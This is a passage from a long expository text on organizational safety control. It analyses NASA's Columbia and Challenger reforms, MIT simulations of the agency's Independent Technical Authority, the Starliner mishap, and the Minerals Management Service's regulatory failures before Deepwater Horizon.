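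A government mapping agency had already agreed to supply NASA with images on request. According to hearing testimony published by SpaceRef, NASA had to state how urgent the problem was. Ham repeatedly described foam as a maintenance matter, and a manager who believed that had no reason to call the request urgent. The managers' belief about the wing therefore helped prevent the imaging that could have corrected it.

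Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a computer model for estimating damage to tiles. The foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the pieces Crater was designed for. The Boeing engineers who ran it in Houston had recently taken over from a more experienced group in California, and this was their first mission without that group's guidance. A few months earlier, the program had predicted in a risk assessment that the move would make missions riskier.

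The team presented its results to the Mission Evaluation Room in 40 minutes and left out a slide asking for better pictures. The room's manager cut the briefing to a three-minute item for Ham's team that omitted the uncertainties. When Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers stayed silent. Safety representatives sat in all three groups and agreed with what they heard.

The Board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that it was unsafe to fly, when they normally had to show that it was safe. David Graham made the same complaint about the FDA. But acting on weaker evidence of harm could deprive patients of useful drugs, while taking a few photographs of a wing would have required very little of NASA.

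The Board later described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home. Both were uncertain and depended on someone first finding the damage. Some managers had told the Board that pictures would have made no difference because nobody could have repaired the wing, but they had not studied the question. If they had been right, better feedback would have been useless, because NASA would have had no control action to take in response.

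### What NASA repaired after Challenger

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, when hot gas leaked past rubber seals (O-rings) in a booster rocket. O-rings had been eroding on shuttle flights for years. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended a delay because of the cold, but NASA managers objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion. The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

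| Problem in 1986 | What NASA did | Situation by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff lacked independence | Created a headquarters safety office | The office lacked direct authority, and programs still paid for the centers' safety work |
| NASA had cut its safety staff | Hired more | NASA had cut them again and given more of the work to contractors |
| Nobody tracked recurring faults well | Set up databases and trend analysis | The main database left out foam strikes that managers had not declared anomalies |
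| The launch schedule was too ambitious | Promised to put safety first | The space station deadline had brought the pressure back |

Unlike the others, the control in the first row never worked as the Commission intended. The Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but let each center keep its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. Congress's auditors pointed out in 1990 that the centers' safety staff still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, but NASA did not change this.

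The other controls did improve, but they later weakened. NASA flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle in the 17 years between the accidents, and some people concluded that it had more safety checks than it needed. In 1995, a review team led by Christopher Kraft called the shuttle about as safe as current technology allowed, recommended cutting safety staff, and dismissed those who objected as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". In 1999, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risk and that its safety organization was not independent enough. NASA's leaders therefore had feedback about their weakening controls more than three years before the second accident.

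Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld represent this decline in a simple system dynamics model. In the model, meeting the launch schedule raises expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more. Fixing problems makes people complacent, so they put less effort into safety. As with the restaurant inspectorate, the cuts look harmless because their effects are delayed. The researchers suggest that standards enforced from outside could protect safety work from budget and schedule pressure. They did not test the model against NASA's data, and they note that it fits many other major accidents equally well. The model therefore offers a plausible explanation for the decline but cannot show how much each factor contributed.

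The Board looked for organizations that had kept their safety controls intact. The US Navy's reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It kept technical authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and its director served at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches, reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for those launches, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The Board recommended that NASA create a similarly independent technical authority to control requirements and waivers. These examples show that independence can last, but they are weaker evidence that it caused the good results, because the Board chose organizations that were already successful, and Air Force and commercial launches may have differed in other ways.

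### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had studied the Challenger decision for years before Columbia was lost, joined the Board's staff. Her *System Effects* attributes both accidents to three conditions.

She calls the first the normalization of deviance. Engineers found a fault the design did not allow, judged it tolerable and flew again. Each safe return made the fault seem more normal, so they accepted a slightly worse case the next time. Warnings were hard to recognize because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, and because every mission had many other faults.

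The culture of production made this easier. Congress and the White House wanted ambitious results on a limited budget, and NASA came to value schedules and efficiency alongside engineering. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a problem the shuttle seemed to withstand.

Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization can hide the seriousness of a problem without anyone keeping a secret. Everyone at NASA knew about the foam. Senior managers and safety staff relied on the project engineers to tell them what it meant, so each review confirmed the original judgment.

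Much of Vaughan's account translates easily into STAMP. Normalization is a process model that drifts away from reality, structural secrecy is a failure of feedback, and the culture of production is pressure from higher controllers. Neither account attributes the accident to careless individuals. After Vaughan gave a talk at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked her why replacing the engineers who had backed down would not solve the problem.

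The accounts differ over why managers ignored the warnings. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a "culture of denial", in which managers listened to people who told them what they wanted to hear. Vaughan thinks that, for most of the foam's history, people followed the rules and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. Her view fits the years before Columbia's launch better, because the Board found no set of memos about foam comparable to those worried engineers wrote about the O-rings before Challenger. Denial seems to fit Columbia's flight better, because engineers did object then, and managers demanded proof while refusing to get the pictures the engineers wanted.

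The difference affects the remedy. An independent safety office can help when managers suppress bad news, because it gives engineers another way to report it, but engineers who consider a fault normal will report it as normal to any office. Vaughan supports stronger safety offices and also wants outside social scientists to observe organizations from within and question their assumptions. She would replace these observers every year so that they don't adopt the assumptions themselves. She is less confident than Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld that a redesign will last, because reforms have unexpected effects and NASA cannot control its own budget.

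These accounts are not fully independent, so their similarity does not strongly confirm them. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents. Leveson took part in the Board's forum on safety programs, and her paper takes most of its facts from the Board's report. The facts about funding, staffing and waivers are better supported, because auditors and review teams had documented many of them before Columbia's final flight.

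## Testing a redesign in advance: NASA's independent technical authority

The Board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted somebody other than the shuttle program to control technical requirements and waivers. NASA responded by creating the Independent Technical Authority, a network of senior engineers under the agency's chief engineer. NASA recruited people from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, to help design it. In 2005, when it had only begun to carry out the plan, NASA asked Leveson's group at MIT to help assess it. The researchers could look for flaws while NASA still had time to fix them, whereas the Walkerton and Vioxx studies explained losses after they happened. The authority's own program paid for part of the work, so the researchers depended to some extent on the body they were examining.

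The chief engineer could not judge every technical question himself, so he issued "warrants" that let other engineers decide on his behalf. Some warrant holders were responsible for a particular system, and others for a field of engineering. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers who helped them while also working on NASA's projects.

### From a hazard to job descriptions

*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) sets out the steps of the analysis and defines the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. The word "poor" causes the same difficulty as "unsafe" did in the Vioxx study, because nobody can directly observe whether the hazard is present. The researchers later had to look for things NASA could measure.

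They derived four requirements from the hazard:

1. Safety comes first in technical decisions, and cost and schedule do not influence the technical judgment.
2. Highly qualified experts make these decisions, with broad participation from the workforce.
3. Good hazard analyses are available from the earliest design work until the system retires.
4. People can raise technical concerns and get them resolved.

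The researchers divided these into eighteen narrower requirements and matched each to the posts responsible for it. Leveson's example is the requirement that NASA set, enforce and maintain up-to-date safety standards. The chief engineer had this duty but shared parts of it with four other parties. Discipline warrant holders approved standards in their own fields, and trusted agents represented them on committees. A separate standards program coordinated the work, and the headquarters safety office wrote general standards for safety and hazard analysis.

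This matching exposed several gaps. One of the eighteen requirements was a way to complain about the authority itself, and NASA's plan had none. Engineers had to send all technical concerns through the warrant holders, so an engineer who thought a warrant holder was wrong had no defined channel for saying so. Columbia's engineers had struggled to get their concerns past their managers, and the new design could have created the same problem with warrant holders.

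The plan also made no one responsible for ensuring that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions. The centers' safety offices had done much of the hazard analysis, and NASA was moving it to the engineering organization. Leveson thought it belonged there, but the plan did not make clear who would provide the resources, update the analyses or check whether each new anomaly was dangerous.

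Other duties belonged to more than one office. The headquarters safety office kept some technical standards, including those for crewed spacecraft, while others moved to the authority. Without a clear division, the two could issue conflicting standards, or each could assume the other was handling a standard.

### About 250 risks

The next step was to identify how each post could fail in its duties. The authority could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on the spacecraft. The danger of blocking something safe is easy to forget in a body created after an accident. If warrant holders refused too much, NASA's managers would stop supporting them, and the authority would lose the influence it needed to prevent a dangerous launch.

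Leveson's group at MIT applied these four types of failure to every post and identified about 250 risks. NASA had meanwhile done its own assessment, in which risk experts interviewed the people involved and held meetings, and identified about 100. According to Leveson, the MIT list included all of NASA's risks, although her group had compiled it without seeing NASA's results.

That overlap is better evidence for the method than the larger total of 250 risks. Many of the 250 were closely related, because people with similar duties can fail in similar ways. The MIT group also included Congress, the White House and NASA's administrator in its analysis, which added a few more risks. Leveson acknowledges that NASA's experts may have thought of some of the other risks and discarded them.

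NASA could not investigate 250 risks at once, so the researchers sorted them into three groups:

- **Immediate concerns** needed attention in the first assessment. One was whether people at NASA actually supported the authority.
- **Longer-term concerns** would grow or become measurable later, such as whether good engineers would want to succeed the first warrant holders.
- **Routine concerns** were important, but NASA could handle them through ordinary inspections and similar procedures.

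Waivers show how the analysis led from a general requirement to something NASA could count:

1. NASA must enforce its safety standards.
2. The chief engineer must therefore approve every exception, a duty he delegates to the system warrant holder.
3. The warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver.
4. This could happen because the warrant holder has too little time to evaluate the request.
5. NASA should therefore track how many problems the authority is investigating, since a growing number means that its staff are becoming overloaded.

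Lack of time was only one possible cause. The warrant holder might also have poor information or training, or give in to pressure from the program. Each cause would call for a different indicator. NASA could not tell from the list alone which cause mattered most, so the researchers used a simulation to find out.

### The model behind the simulation

The group already had a model of the shuttle program. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) describe it in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* as a test of whether engineers can model and design a safety culture as they would a physical system. They criticized Vaughan's account of normalized deviance for oversimplifying the engineering problems and giving little practical guidance. They wanted a model that could show managers when the organization was drifting toward danger.

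In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) turned the simple diagram of launch pressure and complacency into a simulation. In the simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles, increasing unnoticed while the program looked successful. They concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when things seem to be going well.

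They then built a larger model from accident reports, books, interviews with current and former employees, and Leveson's long experience with NASA. In one experiment, they increased the share of work that NASA contracted out. This made little difference to risk at first, but past a certain point NASA could no longer oversee the contractors or make sure that their work fitted together, and risk rose sharply.

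Another experiment represented an independent authority by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for the people making safety decisions. Risk fell substantially, but this is a weak test because the assumptions already included most of the benefits NASA hoped to get. It was more useful to ask whether a real authority could keep those benefits.

To study this, the researchers built a version with nine connected submodels. One submodel computed risk, and seven covered the launch rate, the aging of the shuttle, managers' perception of success, money for safety, the skill and number of safety staff, the quality of their work, and how well NASA learned from incidents. The ninth represented the authority, including its workload, prestige and ability to attract good engineers.

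The researchers tested each submodel separately before connecting them. For instance, they checked whether spending on safety stayed constant without budget or schedule pressure. Such checks can catch a badly built submodel, but they cannot show that the complete model behaves like NASA.

### Two futures for the same authority

The researchers ran the simulation 200 times, each time randomly raising or lowering the values that described the authority by up to 30 percent. The authority became more effective at first in every run, and then the results split into two patterns.

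In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time but gradually became less effective. As accidents and serious incidents became rare, safety began to look like a solved problem, and NASA moved resources to more urgent work. Safety analyses got worse, and so did the authority's decisions, which depended on them. The decline eventually leveled off.

In the remaining runs, the authority had too few resources, too little support or a similar combination of weaknesses. Its early success soon faded, and a reinforcing loop began. As the authority weakened, it did less to control risk, so serious incidents became more frequent. NASA responded by spending more on safety, but by then the authority had lost so much credibility that it could do little with the money. Its overworked staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying, and risk rose further.

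The bad runs therefore suggest that NASA could not rely on an accident to restore the authority's influence. Early support may matter more to a new authority than a large budget after something has gone wrong.

The 75 percent figure depends on starting values and a 30 percent range that the researchers chose, so it is not the probability that NASA's reform would succeed. If they had assumed a weaker authority at the start, more of the runs might have collapsed. Thousands of extra runs would have made the percentage more precise, but they would have relied on the same assumptions.

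The simulation's time scale of 1,000 months, or about 83 years, is also hard to take literally. In a sample successful run, a serious accident or incident occurs around month 850, and the 2005 paper connects it to aging equipment. But according to the 2007 report, the researchers inserted an accident near the end of the runs to see how the system would respond, so the late accident does not show that even a successful authority would eventually fail.

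### How help turns into a bottleneck

The simulation also showed how investigating problems could start to make things worse. When problems increase, the authority's staff can work harder and clear them (a balancing loop). But if there are too many, people take shortcuts and some of their repairs fail, which creates more problems to investigate.

Suppose the staff can properly handle 20 problems a month and 16 new ones arrive. If one repair in ten fails and the problem comes back, the total workload settles at

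$$\frac{16}{1 - 0.1} \approx 17.8$$

problems a month, which the staff can still manage. If hurried work raises the failure rate to one in four, the workload is $16/0.75 \approx 21.3$. That is more than they can handle, so they hurry more, and still more repairs fail. The same 16 new problems a month can produce a stable office or a growing backlog, depending on how well the staff repair them. These numbers are invented, but they show why an office can appear to cope until shortly before it stops coping.

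Dulac and colleagues thought this bottleneck was a reason to spread technical decisions among more people. They also found a weakness in the authority's independence. Warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, which protected them from schedule pressure, but the trusted agents who supplied their information did not. These agents divided their time between the warrant holders and the projects they were supposed to help check. If a project fell behind, its managers could demand more of a trusted agent's time, and the warrant holder would get less or worse information.

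### Which measurements warn early

A leading indicator changes early enough for NASA to act before risk has risen much, while a lagging indicator confirms a rise that has already happened. In the simulation, waivers accumulated mostly after risk had begun to climb quickly, which made them a lagging indicator, although many people would expect a growing number of waivers to be a good warning.

| What NASA could measure | What happened in the simulation | Main weakness |
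|---|---|---|
| Outstanding waivers | Increased after risk began to rise quickly | The warning comes late |
| Problems under investigation | Increased at about the same time as risk | Misses problems that nobody reports |
| Quality and turnover of the authority's staff | Researchers proposed it as a sign of the authority's declining credibility | Measures credibility only indirectly |

The second measurement rises together with risk, so it gives no advance notice, although the researchers called it a leading indicator. It is still useful because NASA can count investigations but cannot measure risk directly.

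It would probably have missed the danger from foam before Columbia's last flight, because managers had refused to declare the October 2002 foam loss an anomaly. The researchers recognized that warrant holders might not hear about problems and suggested also checking NASA's problem database. But undeclared foam strikes were missing from that database too, so an independent count has to include events that managers consider normal.

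The third measurement avoids some of this difficulty. Engineers know which jobs carry influence, and the best engineers will stop applying to an authority that managers ignore. NASA could track who applied, who left and how good the replacements were. But people may also leave for better pay or because of budget cuts, so NASA would need to find out why they left.

The simulation also helped the researchers rank the 250 risks. About three quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in the model, and the researchers rated these risks low, medium or high according to how much those variables differed between runs. The authority's effectiveness differed greatly. The shuttle's age relative to its design life differed much less, and was higher when the authority succeeded, because safer shuttles could make more flights. The remaining quarter, about 60 risks, had no corresponding variable and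 so could not be rated this way.

Dulac and colleagues said the proposed indicators still needed evaluation on the real system. The simulation could show which measurements were worth testing, but not how reliable they would be as warnings for NASA.

### A second simulation, for a new spacecraft

NASA's exploration directorate then asked the group to study Constellation, its program to replace the shuttle and return astronauts to the Moon. For this model, Dulac and colleagues interviewed 44 NASA employees at headquarters and three centers. The employees described the risks that worried them and commented on drafts of the model, so the researchers relied less on accident reports and their own impressions.

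Enforcing the schedule aggressively changed the simulated completion time by less than 2 percent but made the finished spacecraft much less safe. In the model, pressure speeds up work at first, but tired staff become less productive and make mistakes that need correcting. Giving safety work a higher priority improved safety and reduced cost, because engineers caught more problems early in the design. Giving safety staff more influence made the spacecraft safer but slightly increased its cost and completion time.

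These results go against the common assumption that safety always competes with the budget and schedule, but they depend heavily on how much rework the researchers thought early safety analysis would prevent. Constellation ended in 2010 before it carried any astronauts, so NASA could not compare the simulation with a finished spacecraft.

One result was that unless the directorate hired faster, it would inherit the shuttle program's low ratio of NASA employees to contractors. In the model, a higher ratio led to safer systems. This agreed with the earlier contracting experiment, in which risk jumped once NASA could no longer oversee the work it had contracted out.

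### What became of the authority

NASA changed its technical authority before anyone could see whether the original design would follow the models' good runs or their bad ones. In their 2007 report, Dulac and colleagues warned that the models, based on a plan from March 2005, no longer matched the agency's structure. By then NASA had dropped the system of warrants and was delegating technical authority through the chief engineer and the directors of its centers.

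Some outsiders already doubted NASA's progress in 2005. A task group had checked whether the agency had carried out the Board's recommendations for returning the shuttle to flight, and seven of its members added their own observations to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They warned that judging each recommendation separately could give an impression of accomplishment that did not reflect the whole effort. The MIT group had looked at the connections between offices for a similar reason.

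The shuttle made 22 more flights before it retired in 2011, and all the crews returned safely. That record is encouraging but weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of another 22 flights without a loss would have been $(111/113)^{22}$, or about two in three. NASA also changed the external tank and began to inspect the orbiter for damage in flight, so even a drop in risk would not show that the authority caused it.

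### Starliner and the return of old problems

More recent evidence comes from Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. During its first crewed flight, in 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and astronaut Butch Wilmore had to fly it manually. Helium leaked from seven of the eight manifolds in the service module. NASA eventually brought Wilmore and his crewmate, Suni Williams, home in a SpaceX capsule.

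In February 2026 NASA released an investigation report and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) lists the root causes that the investigators identified:

- NASA's hands-off contract limited what it knew about Starliner's development.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and it did not sufficiently oversee its subcontractors.
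- The culture of NASA's Commercial Crew Program put the success of its suppliers ahead of technical rigor.

The first cause closely resembles the result of the MIT contracting experiment. The Columbia Board had described a similar problem with NASA's move from oversight to "insight", so the simulation's finding was not unique. The third cause involves the kind of pressure that technical authority is supposed to resist. NASA had kept a form of that authority after dropping the warrants, but it evidently did not protect the agency enough in this case. It is unclear from the public list of root causes whether the people who held that authority lacked information, independence or influence. Under the MIT method, each would be a separate flaw with its own repair.

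NASA's delay in declaring a mishap was another problem. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel responded in its 2025 annual report by recommending that NASA declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly. Delayed declarations give anyone tracking the number of serious incidents a falsely reassuring picture. Until the investigation report came out, NASA's public plans had seemed fairly optimistic, and The Space Review noted that they included a cargo test flight as early as April 2026.

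In June 2026, that flight was possibly still a year away. Spaceflight Now reported that NASA had clarified who was responsible for what during missions and set up a team to check that Boeing had properly tested the propulsion system. Boeing's mission managers now worked directly with NASA's. The MIT group had recommended similar repairs to coordination and feedback. NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of 28 anomalies from the earlier flight but still had to address overheating around the thrusters. Closing an anomaly does not guarantee that its cause is gone, as NASA's repeated repairs of foam damage showed.

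### Technical authority under new pressure

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) describes leadership, risk management and safety culture as the panel's main focus over the previous two years. According to NASA, the panel named technical authority in its report for 2025 as one of several connected challenges, along with staffing, contracts, budgets and the growing complexity of spaceflight.

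SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes the panel's concern that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. Meanwhile, the agency was buying more spaceflight as a service from companies, which made it less clear who was accountable for safety. Even an engineer with full authority to reject a dangerous design needs colleagues who understand the design well enough to find the danger. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reported that the panel wanted NASA to change how it chose contracts for human spaceflight and to strengthen its oversight.

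NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted much of this criticism. He said the agency would convert some contractor jobs into government posts and reconsider when to build spacecraft and when to buy them. The MIT simulations also supported a larger share of NASA employees, but Isaacman would need to keep experienced people as well as create positions.

The decline the panel described only partly matches the simulation. In its successful runs, the authority weakened mainly because safety came to seem like a solved problem, whereas the panel put more emphasis on budget cuts, departing staff and new kinds of contracts. The simulation included money and staffing, but the researchers built it for the shuttle, which NASA owned. A company that owns its spacecraft and sells rides has more control over what NASA can see.

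Schedule pressure was also a concern in Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. The plan for Artemis III combined the first crewed landing since 1972 with a new lander, new spacesuits, and refueling in space. The panel called this a "stacking of firsts", judged the mission high risk and asked NASA to reconsider it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. NASA announced major changes to the program two days after the panel's report, but the panel may not have caused them, since Isaacman said that NASA had already begun making changes.

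The panel was still concerned after the changes, and in October 2026 it was preparing to recommend that NASA also re-examine Artemis IV, by then the mission due to land astronauts on the Moon (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026)). The panel's chair, Susan Helms, was one of the seven task group members who had warned in 2005 that NASA's completed reforms might look better individually than together.

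## One agency for oil revenue and safety: the Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the US Interior Department, had to weigh the safety of offshore drilling against the revenue from it, much as NASA's managers had to weigh the shuttle's safety against its launch schedule. From 1982, the MMS leased tracts of seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In fiscal year 2008, it paid out a record of about $23 billion in revenue from oil, gas and minerals, offshore and on federal and tribal land.

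On 20 April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while its crew was closing BP's Macondo well, which BP planned to reopen for production. Eleven people died, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. The cement at the bottom of the well had not held back the oil and gas. The crew misread a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to check whether anything leaks in. They then began pumping in seawater to replace the heavier drilling mud that held the gas down. The last barrier, a stack of valves on the seabed called a blowout preventer, failed to seal the well.

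*Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson's 2011 testimony to a Senate committee, presented a safety control structure for the well. The hazard was an uncontrolled surge of gas up the well, and MMS's main control actions were to approve plans and issue permits. But the testimony is short, and nobody seems to have published a CAST study that examines MMS as closely as Couturier examined the FDA. The official inquiries did not use STAMP's terms, so a STAMP description of the agency's control flaws has to be inferred from their findings.

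### Two goals with different feedback

A month after the explosion, President Obama set up a national commission to investigate the spill. The commission thought the agency's two roles conflicted. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote, in a passage quoted by Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

Combining revenue and safety in one agency could matter even if nobody at MMS chose revenue over safety, because the two goals produced different feedback. Operators complained at once when a permit was late, since a rig like Deepwater Horizon cost around $1 million a day to run, but a review that was too hasty usually had no consequences.

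Figures from the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) show how a growing workload could weaken a safety constraint. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, probably because companies were plugging old wells before hurricanes could damage them. By 2010 the district was receiving ten more applications a week than it could process and had a backlog of about 400. The 2009 total is about 41 a week, which suggests that the staff could handle about 31. Keeping up would have meant spending roughly a quarter less time on each application, which would have weakened the safety review without any official deciding to do so. The inspector general found no evidence that the workload had led to an improper approval, but warned that tired engineers under pressure from operators were more likely to make mistakes.

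MMS had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 some twenty years later, while the number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf rose from 65 to more than 600, according to figures given at a 2010 congressional hearing. The Commission found that the agency's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, as deepwater development was expanding.

The number of Gulf drilling rigs working in deep water hardly changed between 2000 and 2009. The inspector general reported that their share of all Gulf rigs almost doubled, from 19 percent to 37 percent, but the total number of rigs fell from about 200 to about 100. More complicated equipment and the age of many production platforms were a bigger problem for inspectors than the number of rigs they had to visit.

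Oil companies paid petroleum engineers much more than the government did, which made it hard for MMS to hire them. The agency's workforce plan classed computer and personnel specialists as "mission-critical" but left out inspectors, who had no formal training program. The law required MMS to inspect every facility once a year, but in 2008 two district offices began visiting low-risk facilities every other year. They relied on operators to do their own inspections in between and did not require them to submit the results.

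### Safety rules that depended on the industry

MMS wrote many of its rules by adopting standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. This was practical because the association's members knew more about new equipment than the government did. But the association also lobbied against regulation, and adopting its standards meant that the industry MMS was supposed to control helped set its own constraints. The Commission concluded that weaknesses in the association's standards had also weakened federal regulation.

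In 1991 MMS proposed requiring companies to run safety management programs that would analyze hazards, control changes to equipment and procedures, and train workers. The American Petroleum Institute published a voluntary version, Recommended Practice 75, in 1993, and MMS put off its rule to see how well the voluntary approach worked. It returned to the idea in 2006, and in 2009 proposed making four parts of such a program compulsory. BP and other companies objected that their voluntary programs were already succeeding. The rule was still pending when Deepwater Horizon exploded, and the Interior Department made all of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory in October 2010.

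MMS could defend each delay as a chance to gather evidence, but together the delays left a control action missing for almost twenty years. The evidence could also be misleading. Leveson distinguishes occupational safety, which is about injuries to individual workers, from system safety, which is about hazards such as blowouts. Companies can count days lost to injury much more easily than measure how close a well is to blowing out, so a good injury record may convince managers that the whole operation is safe. On the day of the explosion, executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were aboard partly to celebrate seven years without a lost-time injury.

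Leveson also disputes the industry's description of major accidents as "low-probability" events. Her testimony cites 79 spills in the Gulf between 2006 and 2009, or about six a year, but 79 over four years is about twenty a year. The Commission counted 79 losses of well control from 1996 to 2009, which is about six a year. At that rate, MMS had regular warnings that wells could get out of control, although few of these events were nearly as severe as Macondo.

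### From a weekly test to a failed blowout preventer

The blowout preventer on a deepwater well includes blind shear rams, blades that can cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Federal rules required crews to test every seven days that the rams worked. A company could ask MMS for a "departure", permission to deviate from a rule. The inspector general found several departures that allowed tests every fourteen days instead.

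Companies often asked for the extra time because a test meant moving the drill pipe out of the way, which delayed drilling. They were supposed to justify every request, but some did not, and engineers approved their requests anyway. The inspector general could not tell whether the longer intervals were necessary or just convenient. Of the 3,370 drilling permits the Gulf office had approved since 2005, 675 contained at least one departure.

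The effect of a longer interval is simple to estimate. If hidden faults occur at random at a low rate $\lambda$, and a crew tests the rams every $T$ days, then the rams are broken without anyone knowing for a fraction of the time equal to about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

Going from seven days to fourteen doubles that fraction.

MMS also lacked the feedback it needed to notice the effects of its decisions. Inspectors watched a blowout preventer test only if one happened during their visit, and companies did not have to tell them when tests were due. Some crews stopped work until the inspector left the platform. Engineers who approved changes to wells by telephone at night could not use the agency's permit databases, for security reasons. One said he wrote down what the operator told him and made an educated guess without a technical drawing.

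Even weekly testing of the rams would not have been enough at Macondo. A forensic examination found that the drill pipe had moved off center, so the blades could not cut it cleanly. A routine test shows that the rams can close, but it does not reproduce the forces of a blowout. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that a consultant had told MMS six years earlier that blowout preventers might not work in deep water, but the agency required no changes. A statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing described the companies as on the "honor system" because MMS had let them decide how to comply with one of its requirements.

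BP submitted its plan for closing the well on 16 April, and MMS approved it the same day, although the plan placed a cement plug unusually far below the seabed. According to the Commission's findings, reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), MMS had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test and no detailed requirements for testing the cement, so even an engineer with a week to study the plan would have had little to check it against. More staff could have shortened the backlog, but MMS also needed people who knew enough about deepwater wells to write the missing rules.

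### What Leveson recommended

Leveson told the senators that companies should be mostly responsible for safety because they can affect a well directly, and that the government should make sure they use sound practices. She recommended an independent body to write standards, modeled on one in aviation, and an industry organization to inspect its members, like the one nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island. She was surprised to find no sign that an operational safety group had advised the managers on Deepwater Horizon.

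Drilling plans often have to change within hours as crews learn more about the rock, and Leveson doubted that a regulator could approve every change in time. She suggested that companies analyze their likely decisions in advance and keep safety engineers close to the people making them. This would help with decisions that no one can properly review in a midnight phone call.

Another of her suggestions looks riskier now. The Federal Aviation Administration authorizes experts, including employees of aircraft manufacturers, to approve technical work on its behalf, and she thought the offshore regulator might do the same. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticized how much of that plane's approval the agency had delegated to Boeing. Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it cannot afford to hire, but the regulator needs enough experts of its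 own to check the delegates' work.

Leveson was a consultant to the Commission and helped write its report, so her testimony is not independent support for its conclusions. She also told the senators that she co-owned a company that sells safety engineering services.

### What the split fixed

The Interior Department divided MMS in 2010 and 2011. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over collecting royalties. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) leased tracts and reviewed environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

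The change gave safety staff a director who did not have to meet leasing or revenue goals. The conflict remained in the control structure, however, because BOEM and BSEE still reported to the same assistant secretary, as the OCS Safety Oversight Board, an Interior review panel, had described when outlining the plan. Disagreements between leasing and safety would now go to that official instead of being settled inside one bureau. Congress had gone further with mining in 1977, when it moved safety enforcement from Interior to the Labor Department. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) cites that move as a precedent in arguing for an independent offshore regulator.

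The split also came with plans for more money and staff, so it is hard to know which change made a difference. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reported that the administration had asked for another $100 million and that the agency's director, Michael Bromwich, hoped to add 200 inspectors to the 61 then in the whole country.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put Interior's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk federal programs in 2011. GAO's 2012 audit of the reorganization, *Oil and Gas Management*, found that Interior still had trouble hiring, training and keeping staff. In 2016 GAO reported that BSEE's later restructuring had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in how the bureau investigated accidents and enforced its rules.

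### Whether the double mission was the main problem

Corruption, the simplest charge against MMS, does not explain the missing rules on cement or the inspectors without training. Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026) summarizes a 2008 inspector general's report, which found that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favored clients, and had sex and used drugs with company staff. Much of this took place in the Colorado office that sold oil the government received as royalties, far from the engineers who reviewed wells, though a 2010 report found that some inspectors in Louisiana had also taken gifts.

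A more serious alternative explanation is that MMS mainly lacked money and expertise. Carrigan points out in *Reform in Real Time* that people were debating how to reorganize the government's oil and gas work long before the spill, and that their proposals would have combined functions instead of separating them.

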